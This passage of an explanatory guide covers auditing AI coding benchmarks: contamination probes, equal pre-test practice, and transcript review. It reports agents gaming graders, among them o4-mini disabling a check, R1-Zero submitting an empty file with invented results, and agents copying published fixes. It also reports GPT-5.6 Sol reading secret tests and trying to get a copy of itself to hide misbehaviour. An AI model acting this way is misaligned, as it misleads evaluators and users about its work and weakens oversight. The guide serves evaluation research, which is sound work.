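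Even rare duplicates can raise a score. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of test items. When they trained three models on data with that share of duplicates of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no duplicate in the data. Their search of Olmo 3's real training data had found no duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment does not show how far published MuSR scores are inflated. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* planted exact copies of a mathematics test set in the training data of small models, with at most 344 million parameters. Scores rose with the number of copies, and the gains came from memorisation.

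### Searching the training data

An auditor who has the training data can search it for the benchmark's tasks and answers. A match on a distinctive passage is strong evidence of contamination, but unrelated programs can share a licence notice or standard code. To catch paraphrases, Spiesberger and colleagues represented the meaning of each text as a vector (a list of numbers), found the training examples closest to each test item, and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates. It judged 60% to 85% of those in the closest band to be duplicates. On 190 pairs labelled by hand, it missed real duplicates more often than it flagged false ones, so the true count is probably higher.

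Most developers keep their training data private, but outsiders can still look for a benchmark's answers in public code, as *AgentSeal* did for SWE-bench Pro. As *AgentSeal* notes, finding answers there does not prove that any model memorised them.

### Asking the model to recall the task

A memory probe requires only access to the model. The auditor gives the model part of a task and asks for something it could not work out from that part.

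*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models the text of a bug report, without the project's files, and asked which file contained the fault. Models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but for at most 53% of tasks from projects outside SWE-bench. They also reproduced the corrected code much more closely on SWE-bench Verified than on similar benchmarks. Memory of the tasks would explain these results, but so would familiarity with famous projects. A programmer who knows the web framework Django can often guess which file handles logins, and a customer who uses Django would benefit from a model with that knowledge.

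OpenAI probed more aggressively in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, reference solution and tests. Over 15 turns it tried to draw out details, varying its prompts and sometimes supplying the opening words of the tested model's reply. After each turn a judge model labelled how much new information about the task the reply had revealed, and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 could give away the answers in its questions, another judge checked the strong cases for leaks. People then reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI published.

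OpenAI published one strong case for each model:

- GPT-5.2, given a fragment of a description, produced the exact condition that Django's developers had added to the login code.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in the astronomy library Astropy, recalled the four lines of code involved, and quoted the programmer's comment above them word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, returned details of the description and the patch for a username check, down to the line numbers.

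These cases are good evidence that the answers were in the training data. They don't show how common the problem is, because OpenAI does not say what share of the tasks each model could recall. They also don't show that the benchmark's own files leaked, though the effect on the score is the same whether or not they did. A task's ID is the project's name and the number of the original code change, so a model could have learned to link the ID to the answer from the project's public history.

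Recall alone also doesn't prove that a model used its memory during the test. OpenAI has better evidence of such use from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the audit had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentions the option and tentatively dates it to Django 4.1 or 4.2. If memory explains all 31 passes, it added at least 6.2 points to the model's score. When OpenAI ran its probe on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete patch.

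Surge AI, a company that sells human-written data and evaluation work, checked whether Anthropic's Opus had memorised SWE-bench Verified. Heiner (2026) reports in the talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* that Opus, given the beginning of a prompt from the benchmark, continued it word for word, and that it could also reproduce answers. To account for Opus's general familiarity with famous projects, Surge compared its memory of benchmark material with its memory of other content from the same repositories. If Opus recites the benchmark tasks more readily than neighbouring text of similar age and length, general familiarity with the project cannot be the reason.

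This is a better control than tasks from other projects, but Heiner gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference was. Surge also runs its own benchmark and stands to gain when customers lose faith in public ones. Heiner also claims that the documentation for Opus 4.8 reports a SWE-bench score without disclosing this contamination. That claim should be treated with the same caution until somebody publishes the data.

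### Changing the date, the wording or the order

When tasks have dates, an auditor can compare a model's scores on tasks published before and after its training cutoff, the date of its newest training data. A sharp drop at the cutoff suggests that the model had memorised earlier tasks. But later tasks may be harder, and the stated cutoff may not cover data added late in training. Testing a second model with a different cutoff helps to distinguish memorisation from difficulty. Harder tasks would lower both models' scores at the same date, while memorisation would make each model's scores drop at its own cutoff.

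Release dates are safer than stated training cutoffs, because no model can have trained on text written after its release. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) collected encyclopedia articles, forum posts and scientific papers from 2025 as test material, because all the models they tested were released before that year.

An auditor can also reword a task or change its names and numbers. In GSM-Symbolic (2024), researchers at Apple turned problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions, into templates and filled them with new values. A lower score on the altered problems may mean that the model had relied on the originals, but it may also mean that the new numbers are harder to work with or that the model is sensitive to any change of wording. Erkan, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, notes that changing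 one word of a prompt can swing a score, and *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) treats this sensitivity as a separate defect of multiple-choice tests. To find out which explanation is right, the auditor can reword some tasks that the model cannot have seen and check whether the score falls as much.

A model whose score doesn't drop when the questions are reworded may still have seen the answers in another form. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded MuSR questions, its accuracy on the originals rose by about 20 points, roughly as much as when they trained it on the originals.

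Another test uses the order of the questions. A benchmark file often lists its items in an arbitrary order, and a model that trained on the file may have learned that order. The auditor calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole list in its published order, then does the same for random shuffles. If the model had not seen the file, the published order would have only a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 shuffles. The calculation requires the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release. The test also fails if the published order wasn't arbitrary, since items sorted by topic are easier to predict in sequence, and it cannot detect copies that were shuffled or reworded before training.

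### Writing a fresh twin

An auditor can estimate how many points contamination added by writing new tasks to the same specification, keeping them private, and testing the model on both sets. GSM1k did this for GSM8K in 2024 with newly written arithmetic problems. The new tasks may be harder than the public ones, so the auditor also needs a reference group that has seen neither set, such as people, or models trained before the public set appeared.

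| | Public set | Fresh set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Reference group | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Excess drop | | | 7 |

The reference group's 5-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the fresh tasks are. Subtracting it from the model's 12-point drop leaves 7 points that prior exposure could explain.

The subtraction assumes that harder tasks lower a strong system's score by as many points as a weak one's, which is doubtful near the top of the scale. An alternative is to compare odds. The reference group's odds of success fell from 60:40 to 55:45, a factor of 0.81. Applying that factor to the model's odds of 80:20 gives an expected fresh score of 76.5, so the excess becomes 8.5 points. Chance matters more than the choice of scale. If each of the four scores comes from 200 tasks and their errors are independent, the excess has a standard error of about 6.6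 points, so an excess of 7 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks per score, the standard error falls to 2.9 points.

Fresh tasks take a lot of work to write, and later studies of coding have found substitutes that take less work. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* used existing tasks from other projects, but without a reference group, we can't tell whether those tasks were equally hard. Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. The other half serves as a comparison set of the same difficulty.

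In their experiments, training on exact copies of MBPP problems raised accuracy by 17 points on the half used for training and by 2 on the other half, a gap that a fresh twin would expose. Training on semantic duplicates raised it by 9 and 7 points, so a twin would reveal only 2 points of the 9-point gain. On MuSR, both halves gained about 20 points, so a twin would reveal none of the gain.

These gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, which suggests that they would be of little use to a customer. The evidence on MuSR is thin, though. Olmo 3 scored only 28% on the related benchmark, where guessing gives about 24%, so a modest improvement might not have been visible. An auditor should therefore add a benchmark that other people built to test the same ability in a different format, and choose one that the model can partly do.

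### Practising without seeing the answers

Developers can tailor a model's training to a benchmark without including any of the benchmark's questions. They can add quiz-style text to the training data, or choose the data by how well trial models score on the benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one such method, which scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top tenth of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call these practices *training on the test task*.

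Researchers disagree about whether it is legitimate to train a model on tasks of the same kind as the test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) counted such models as contaminated, even when the developer had trained them that way on purpose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it with runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, a practice the organisers did not ban afterwards.

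To measure its effect, they tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon.$$

Here $A$ is the model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used to train it, and $\alpha$ is how fast accuracy rises with $\log C$ above the threshold $c_e$. $r$ is the guessing rate, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models after allowing for computing power. $\theta$ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

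Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before the test. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which is indistinguishable from zero. Older models gained far more from the training, presumably because the newer ones had already practised on similar questions. As a check, the researchers gave the training to only some of the older models. This created gaps of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, which closed when both groups received the same further training.

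The newer models might instead have memorised MMLU's answers, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the models with different question formats. Researchers often score two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer text a model finds most likely to follow the question, without listing the options. Scored that way, newer models had no significant advantage. When all the models had to choose from a list of options, as in MMLU, the newer ones led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. When MMLU was scored without listed options, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1. They were mostly better at the multiple-choice format and didn't know much more than the older models.

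### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them. In their data, Qwen 1.5 appeared better than Llama 2 and Pythia at equal computing power, but after equal practice none of the three model families stood out.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training 1,464 versions in total. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The mean $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

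The rankings may agree more closely after equal practice because they largely reflect which models are bigger and trained for longer. A single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after equal practice, up from 70% before, and models trained with more computing power tended to score higher on that factor. The result may not carry over to coding agents, because none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Equal practice also does not remove the advantage of memorised answers, because training on similar questions does not give the other models the answers that one model has already seen.

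The method needs a training set for each benchmark and permission to train each model, which some commercial providers don't make easy to get. Erkan describes a version that needs less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and trains only ten vectors placed in front of each question, which takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, already ranks models after equal practice. Its page compares an ordinary leaderboard to an exam in which a weaker student who crammed scores higher than a stronger one who didn't prepare.

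Equal practice might also discourage cramming. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game in which developers can spend resources on inflating their scores. Under ordinary testing the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always gain by changing only its own plan, so developers keep chasing small advantages. If every model gets the same tuning before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. This is a mathematical result about idealised developers, and nobody has yet shown that real ones would respond the same way.

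### When practice is real learning

Developers can fairly object that an agent trained on thousands of bug reports may get better at understanding them, which would benefit the shop. Giving every agent equal practice before the comparison would hide that benefit, because the shop would have to use the rival agents without the extra training. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary scores for judging whether a model is ready to deploy, and scores after equal practice for choosing a model to adapt. A shop that buys a finished agent needs the ordinary score, provided that the practice behind it also helps with the shop's work.

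Whether practising for a test makes a model more useful depends on how far the practice transfers. Practice at choosing between listed answers barely helped the newer models once the list was removed. Repairing bugs is much closer to the shop's work, so practising it is more likely to help. An auditor can test this by comparing the practised agent with its earlier version on private code, with vaguer bug reports and tests written in another style. If the practised version still does better, it has learned something the shop can use.

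## Checking how the agent reached its answers

An agent may be able to find a benchmark's answers during the test even if its developer kept them out of the training data. A coding agent has a command line and often an internet connection, and the fixes for many benchmark bugs are public. If the web shop's discount-code bug came from an open-source project, an agent could find the project's fix online, paste it in and pass every test without looking for the fault. An auditor can catch this by reading the transcript, or can block access to the fix and run the same agent again.

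### Looking up the answer and gaming the grader

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, sorts the exploits in its agent tests into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent solves a task using information that the evaluator didn't mean it to have and that it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. Unlike training-data contamination, solution contamination can affect tasks published after the model's release.

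CAISI's *Background* counts both as cheating even if the instructions didn't forbid them and the model didn't understand what the evaluator wanted. The classification depends on the evaluator's intent, so two evaluators who want to measure different things can classify the same search differently.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, which builds coding models, kept finding new routes to the answers as it closed old ones. Over one weekend, a model in training jumped by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, to about 64%, which would have topped the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the company suspected an exploit. The workspace contained the project's version history, including changes made after the bug report, and the model was copying the fix from there.

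Once the later history was removed, agents looked for the project on GitHub, where its developers keep the code. Blocking GitHub helped, but the harness needed the site to install software, and agents also have good reasons to read other projects there. With GitHub blocked, agents tried web archives, other code hosts and software package registries, though not always successfully.

Agents also game graders in more varied ways. In one of CAISI's tests, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made one of a program's internal checks fail, but it disabled the check instead. On CVE-Bench, the test of hacking skill, GPT-4o was supposed to stop a server by exploiting a particular vulnerability. It flooded the server with data instead, and the grader recorded a success because the server had stopped responding. Shao and colleagues constructed a case that would be hard to spot in the submitted code.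 In it, a speed test used the same inputs for its warm-up and its timed run, so a program could store its answers during the warm-up and look them up during the timed run.

### From an open shortcut to a misleading score

BenchJack reached near-perfect scores by attacking graders, which proved only that the shortcuts were available. Shao and colleagues distinguish between a shortcut being available, an agent using it, and someone misreading the score as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. The benchmark's files show whether the agent could access the fix, the transcript shows whether the agent opened it, and the submission and the grader's record show whether the copied code earned credit.

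A score can still be sound if the agent reads a hidden file but then writes its own solution. An agent may copy leaked answers but get no credit for them. A score can also be misleading even when the agent hasn't cheated. For example, the grader for WildClawBench, another agent benchmark, gave full marks to an empty submission.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The share of runs with a misleading score ranged from zero in five of the groups they audited to 67% on Frontier Science, where agents mostly found the scientific paper behind a question and copied its solution. The audit also found misleading scores in 21.7% of its SWE-bench Verified transcripts, but Shao and colleagues had picked those transcripts because they looked suspicious, so that figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

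### Reviewing thousands of transcripts

Few evaluators can read everything their agents write. The UK's AI Security Institute generates thousands of transcripts during its evaluations, each equivalent to dozens of pages, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Evaluators therefore have a model read the transcripts first and flag suspect runs, and then people check the flags.

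The reviewing model needs a written rule for each kind of exploit, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. It should also cite the messages that support each flag so that a person can check the flag quickly. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with an oversensitive reviewer, because people can discard false alarms but may never look at an unflagged run. CAISI uses the saved human verdicts to test later versions of the reviewer. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a guide to this process that CAISI wrote with AISI and other evaluators.

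Evaluators disagree about whether the reviewer should know the result. The coding-tool company Cursor hid it in the study described below, which prevents the reviewer from treating an innocent search as copying just because the run passed. CAISI gives its reviewers both the score and the intended solution, because they had struggled to tell whether an agent had succeeded and had mistaken some honest solutions for exploits (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). An auditor could get much of both benefits by showing the reviewer the intended solution and adding the scores only after it has flagged the runs. CAISI also uses three reviewing models, which each rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and reports detections that average at least 5.

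Researchers have to measure the reviewer's errors against human labels. Shao and colleagues tested their reviewer on 53 hand-labelled transcripts from Frontier Science. Of its 31 flags, 29 were correct, a *precision* of 94%. It caught 29 of the 38 real cases of copying, a *recall* of 76%.

The precision would be much lower on a benchmark where copying is rare. The reviewer had wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions, or about 17%. Suppose an auditor uses it on 1,000 runs, of which 50 copied the answer:

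| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the answer | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Solved it honestly | 158 | 792 | 950 |
| Total | 196 | 804 | 1,000 |

Only about one flag in five would be correct. Twelve honest solutions are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but even a 5% rate would produce more false flags than true ones in this example.

Auditors also have to read some unflagged runs, because they can't find missed exploits by checking only the flagged ones. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, read 50 runs that an automatic classifier had flagged and 50 that it had not. Three of the flags were wrong, and the unflagged runs contained no exploits. But finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% among unflagged runs, which is large relative to the highest exploit rate Thaman reports for any model on the standard tasks, 13.9%.

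### What CAISI found in its past evaluations

CAISI searched logs that it had collected for other purposes, and people confirmed each successful exploit.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a later version of the project's code | 2 by o3 |
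| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Passed the tests with code that clearly wouldn't solve the reported problem | 5 by o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks in CAISI's own version | Produced the required effect without the named vulnerability | Several, by Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

Five extra passes add only one percentage point to o4-mini's score on SWE-benchVerified. Failed exploits were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't raise their scores because the harness restores the tests before grading. The counts can't be used to rank the models because CAISI tested some models more often than others on the same tasks, and its reviewers may have missed some exploits.

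As a result, CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, but lets agents in hacking tests install packages and visit approved sites. It also advises evaluators to remove files that reveal the solution, protect anything the grader relies on, and add hidden tests that check different values from the ones the agent can see. But cutting off documentation that a real engineer would consult may make an agent look less able than it is.

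CAISI also found faults in its own instructions to agents. In its old prompt for CVE-Bench, it told agents not to look up more details of the vulnerability, but didn't tell them they had to use that vulnerability. The new prompt allows them to inspect the software's source code, bans published exploits, and includes a warning that stopping the server by other means will count as a failure. These clearer rules reduced the reviewers' false alarms. CAISI adds that evaluators must enforce the rules they state, or an agent can score higher by ignoring them.

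Publishing transcripts lets outsiders find such problems. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' transcripts that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI was allowing it. The benchmark's documentation did not make the preferred setting clear.

### Cursor's stricter harness

Cursor both reviewed transcripts and closed the shortcuts, and its results show how much the findings of the two methods can differ. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor used a model to review 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, run at the "Max" effort setting. According to the reviewing model, the agent retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful runs. Across all 731 transcripts, the agent found the published change or the corrected file on the web in 57% and took the fix from the version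 history in 9%.

Cursor then ran agents in a stricter harness. Before the agent starts, the harness replaces the project's version history with a single snapshot, and it restores the history only for grading. It also blocks the internet, except for an approved list of package registries. Cursor ran this comparison on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark:

| Benchmark | Agent | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
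|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro.

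The 14-point drop is consistent with the finding that 63% of successes were copied, because the drop estimates how many passes depended on copying, while the 63% estimates how often the agent copied when it could. If the 731 transcripts come from the run that scored 87.1%, Opus 4.8 Max passed about 637 tasks and retrieved the fix for about 401 of them. In the strict harness it passed only about 103 fewer tasks, so it could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those 401 without copying.

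The strict score still only approximates honest ability. Blocking the web also removes documentation, so some of the lost passes may have involved legitimate help. On the other hand, a package registry may carry a later version of the project with the bug already fixed, and CAISI had caught o3 getting a fix this way. The strict harness also can't remove answers that the model memorised in training.

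On SWE-bench Multilingual, switching from the standard harness to the strict one cut Opus 4.8 Max's lead over Opus 4.6 Max from 14.8 points to 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent progress between versions disappeared. The switch also changed the ranking, moving Composer 2.5 from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 Max to 4.5 points behind it.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models hack far more. The results support this for the Claude models, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost only 1.1 to 3.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. Agents also tried to hack more often when Cursor prompted them to keep working without stopping.

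Cursor has a commercial interest in the results because its model, Composer 2.5, competes with Opus, and because it promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, as an alternative to public ones. Cursor still reported that Composer's score dropped the most on SWE-bench Pro, which goes against that interest and makes the study more credible. But Jain reports no human check of the reviewer's flags and no error rate, so the 63% is less certain than the drops in score, which don't depend on a reviewer's judgment.

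### Impossible tasks and planted shortcuts

Researchers can also design a task so that the score reveals a shortcut, for example by making the task impossible. Suppose the instructions for the discount-code bug require a discount on an eleven-item basket, but a test passes only if that basket is charged full price. No agent can follow the instructions and pass, so any pass must come from a shortcut, such as changing the test or writing a special rule for it.

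ImpossibleBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, applies this idea to common coding benchmarks. CAISI reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more often. The design avoids most arguments about what counts as a false pass. It is less useful for judging whether a model meant to cheat, because a programmer who sees a test contradict a written request might reasonably believe the test.

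A planted shortcut leaves an honest solution available. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents tables of synthetic data and asked them to build a program that predicts a value from 50 measurements. In one task, many rows share a source, which could be a customer who appears several times. The value to predict is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the list of measurements, $\beta$ gives the weight of each, and $b_e$ is an offset peculiar to customer $e$ that the measurements can't reveal. The same customers appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can therefore average a customer's earlier values, which include the offset, and score very well. A hidden test contains only new customers, so the trick stops working there. A large gap between the public and hidden scores shows that the agent relied on it.

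In another task, the training data contains hidden near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an agent that doesn't cheat should score 50%. Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each, and two judge models classified the submissions using the code, the logs and both scores. The judges classified an average of 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated customers, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with coin flips.

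The word "hacking" is questionable for some of these runs. If the web shop were predicting spending by its existing customers, it would want the program to use their past purchases. Under the basic instructions, the agent was told to get the best public score but not that the real test would involve new customers. The judges were also instructed to count ordinary tuning that overfit the public test as hacking, even if the agent hadn't meant to exploit anything. The lack of a warning doesn't fully explain the hacking rate, though, which fell only from 60.2% to 54.0% when the instructions explicitly warned against such shortcuts.

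Agents also seem to have noticed that they were using shortcuts. In runs that both judges called hacking, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method at least 88% of the time. But DeepSeek V4 Pro usually presented the shortcut as a successful strategy and questioned its validity in only 1.1% of these runs, so an agent can notice a shortcut without recognising that it is wrong.

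Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark gives agents longer tasks, such as searching a service's logs for the cause of a fault, and includes shortcuts like those found in ordinary test setups. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions didn't mention, and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, found that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented results.

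Exploit rates among 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's basic design and initial training but not its reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. When Thaman made the tasks harder to solve honestly without changing the shortcuts, every model's rate rose, to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. Restricting file access and checking each step more strictly cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

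### Whether these rates predict ordinary conduct

Opus 4.6 had the highest hacking rate of the seven agents in BaitBench, but it lost less than a point in Cursor's strict harness. GPT-5.4 had a lower hacking rate in BaitBench (50.0%) but lost 3.5 to 3.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. These results are compatible because the score drop in Cursor's harness counts only the passes that depended on lookup, while BaitBench plants its shortcuts in the data. They show that an agent's hacking rate with one kind of shortcut doesn't reliably predict how much another kind will inflate its score.

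The cheating rate also depends on the task. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues tried five agents on an ordinary research task, improving the training of a small language model. They saw no clear cheating, even after they added pressure and set unattainable targets. They then moved to smaller tasks, partly because open-ended research always leaves an agent another legitimate change to try, and so less reason to cheat. A low rate can also reflect low effort. Kimi K2.5's rate was 20.8% across all its runs, but more than half of them contained no logged experiment. Among the rest, the rate was 46.8%.

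*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found little hacking on long engineering tasks with a well-protected grader. Fourteen models each attempted 26 tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, eight times. The grader ran separately from the agents' workspace and used hidden cases. AI reviewers read all 2,912 runs, and people confirmed exploit attempts in 38 of them (1.3%). The highest rate for any one model was 5.3%. Only eight of the 38 runs earned any credit, and counting that credit would not have changed any model's rank. People checked only the runs that the AI reviewers flagged, so the reviewers may have missed other exploit attempts.

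Planted shortcuts and impossible tasks are most useful for comparing versions of a model given the same opportunity to hack, or for testing whether a safeguard works. An auditor has to examine a benchmark's own runs to learn how much hacking inflated its score.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Once reviewers have found the exploits, the evaluator has to decide how to score them. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks as intended, passes 20 through exploits and fails 30. Its score is 50% if exploits count as failures, 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 70% if exploits count as successes.

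METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a far larger spread with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, so the figure doesn't measure how long the model can run. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests.

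| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well as on similar tasks |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model would have succeeded |

The estimates differ so much because few tasks determine the long end of the scale. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so reclassifying a handful of long tasks can move the horizon by days. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks. Thaman found that agents tend to cheat more when honest work is harder, so excluding these attempts may also bias the estimate upwards.

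Counting every exploit as a failure can make a model look weaker than it is. In Cursor's test, Opus 4.8 Max apparently could solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had copied without copying them. The best remedy is to block the shortcut and rerun those tasks. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should publish the result under each scoring rule, as METR did.

METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

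### When looking it up is part of the job

Programmers often look things up, so a useful agent should sometimes search too. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a program to reproduce an image and found a well-known small program for a similar problem on its author's website. They consider relating a new problem to a solved one an important engineering skill, so they would not dismiss this as cheating. They also found that telling agents not to copy task-specific solutions reduced lookup but did not end it, though the instruction does make clear which searches an evaluator can fairly penalise.

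An agent can't look up a published fix for a bug in the shop's private code, but the shop wants it to look one up when the bug is in an old version of an open-source library and a newer version fixes it. In a benchmark built from old public bugs, every bug has a published fix somewhere, so open web access makes the agent look better at private repairs than it is.

Cole and colleagues tested how much web search helps agents when the web has no ready answer. They used a fixed snapshot of the web and chose tasks on which existing public methods fell far short. Five models attempted every task with and without access to web search, which changed their average score by 0.003 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best attainable result (95% interval −0.011 to 0.018). Agents rarely searched unless told to, but web access made no measurable difference even when two models were told to research first.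 These tasks are very different from bug repair, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent that benefits from search on public bugs will also benefit on work whose answer isn't online.

A buyer whose agent will have web access can ask for both scores. The sealed score is the safer guide to how the agent will perform on private code, and the open score is relevant to problems that others may already have solved.

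### When the model recognises the test

An agent may behave differently if it works out that it is being tested. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in its workspace, but that copy already included the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. An agent working on a customer's unsolved bug would not have this clue.

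An agent can also look more honest than it is if it avoids exploits when it suspects a test but uses them in real work. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. If later models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

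Reading a model's written reasoning helps only when the model writes down what it is doing. Among models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 28% of exploits had no stated rationale. Evaluators can remove clues such as software newer than the bug, or take tasks from private projects. They can also compare how an agent behaves in tests and in real use, but outside evaluators can't do this from test transcripts alone. OpenAI found incidents while monitoring GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company and shared them with METR. METR says that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

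## Test settings, picking the best run and reusing the same test

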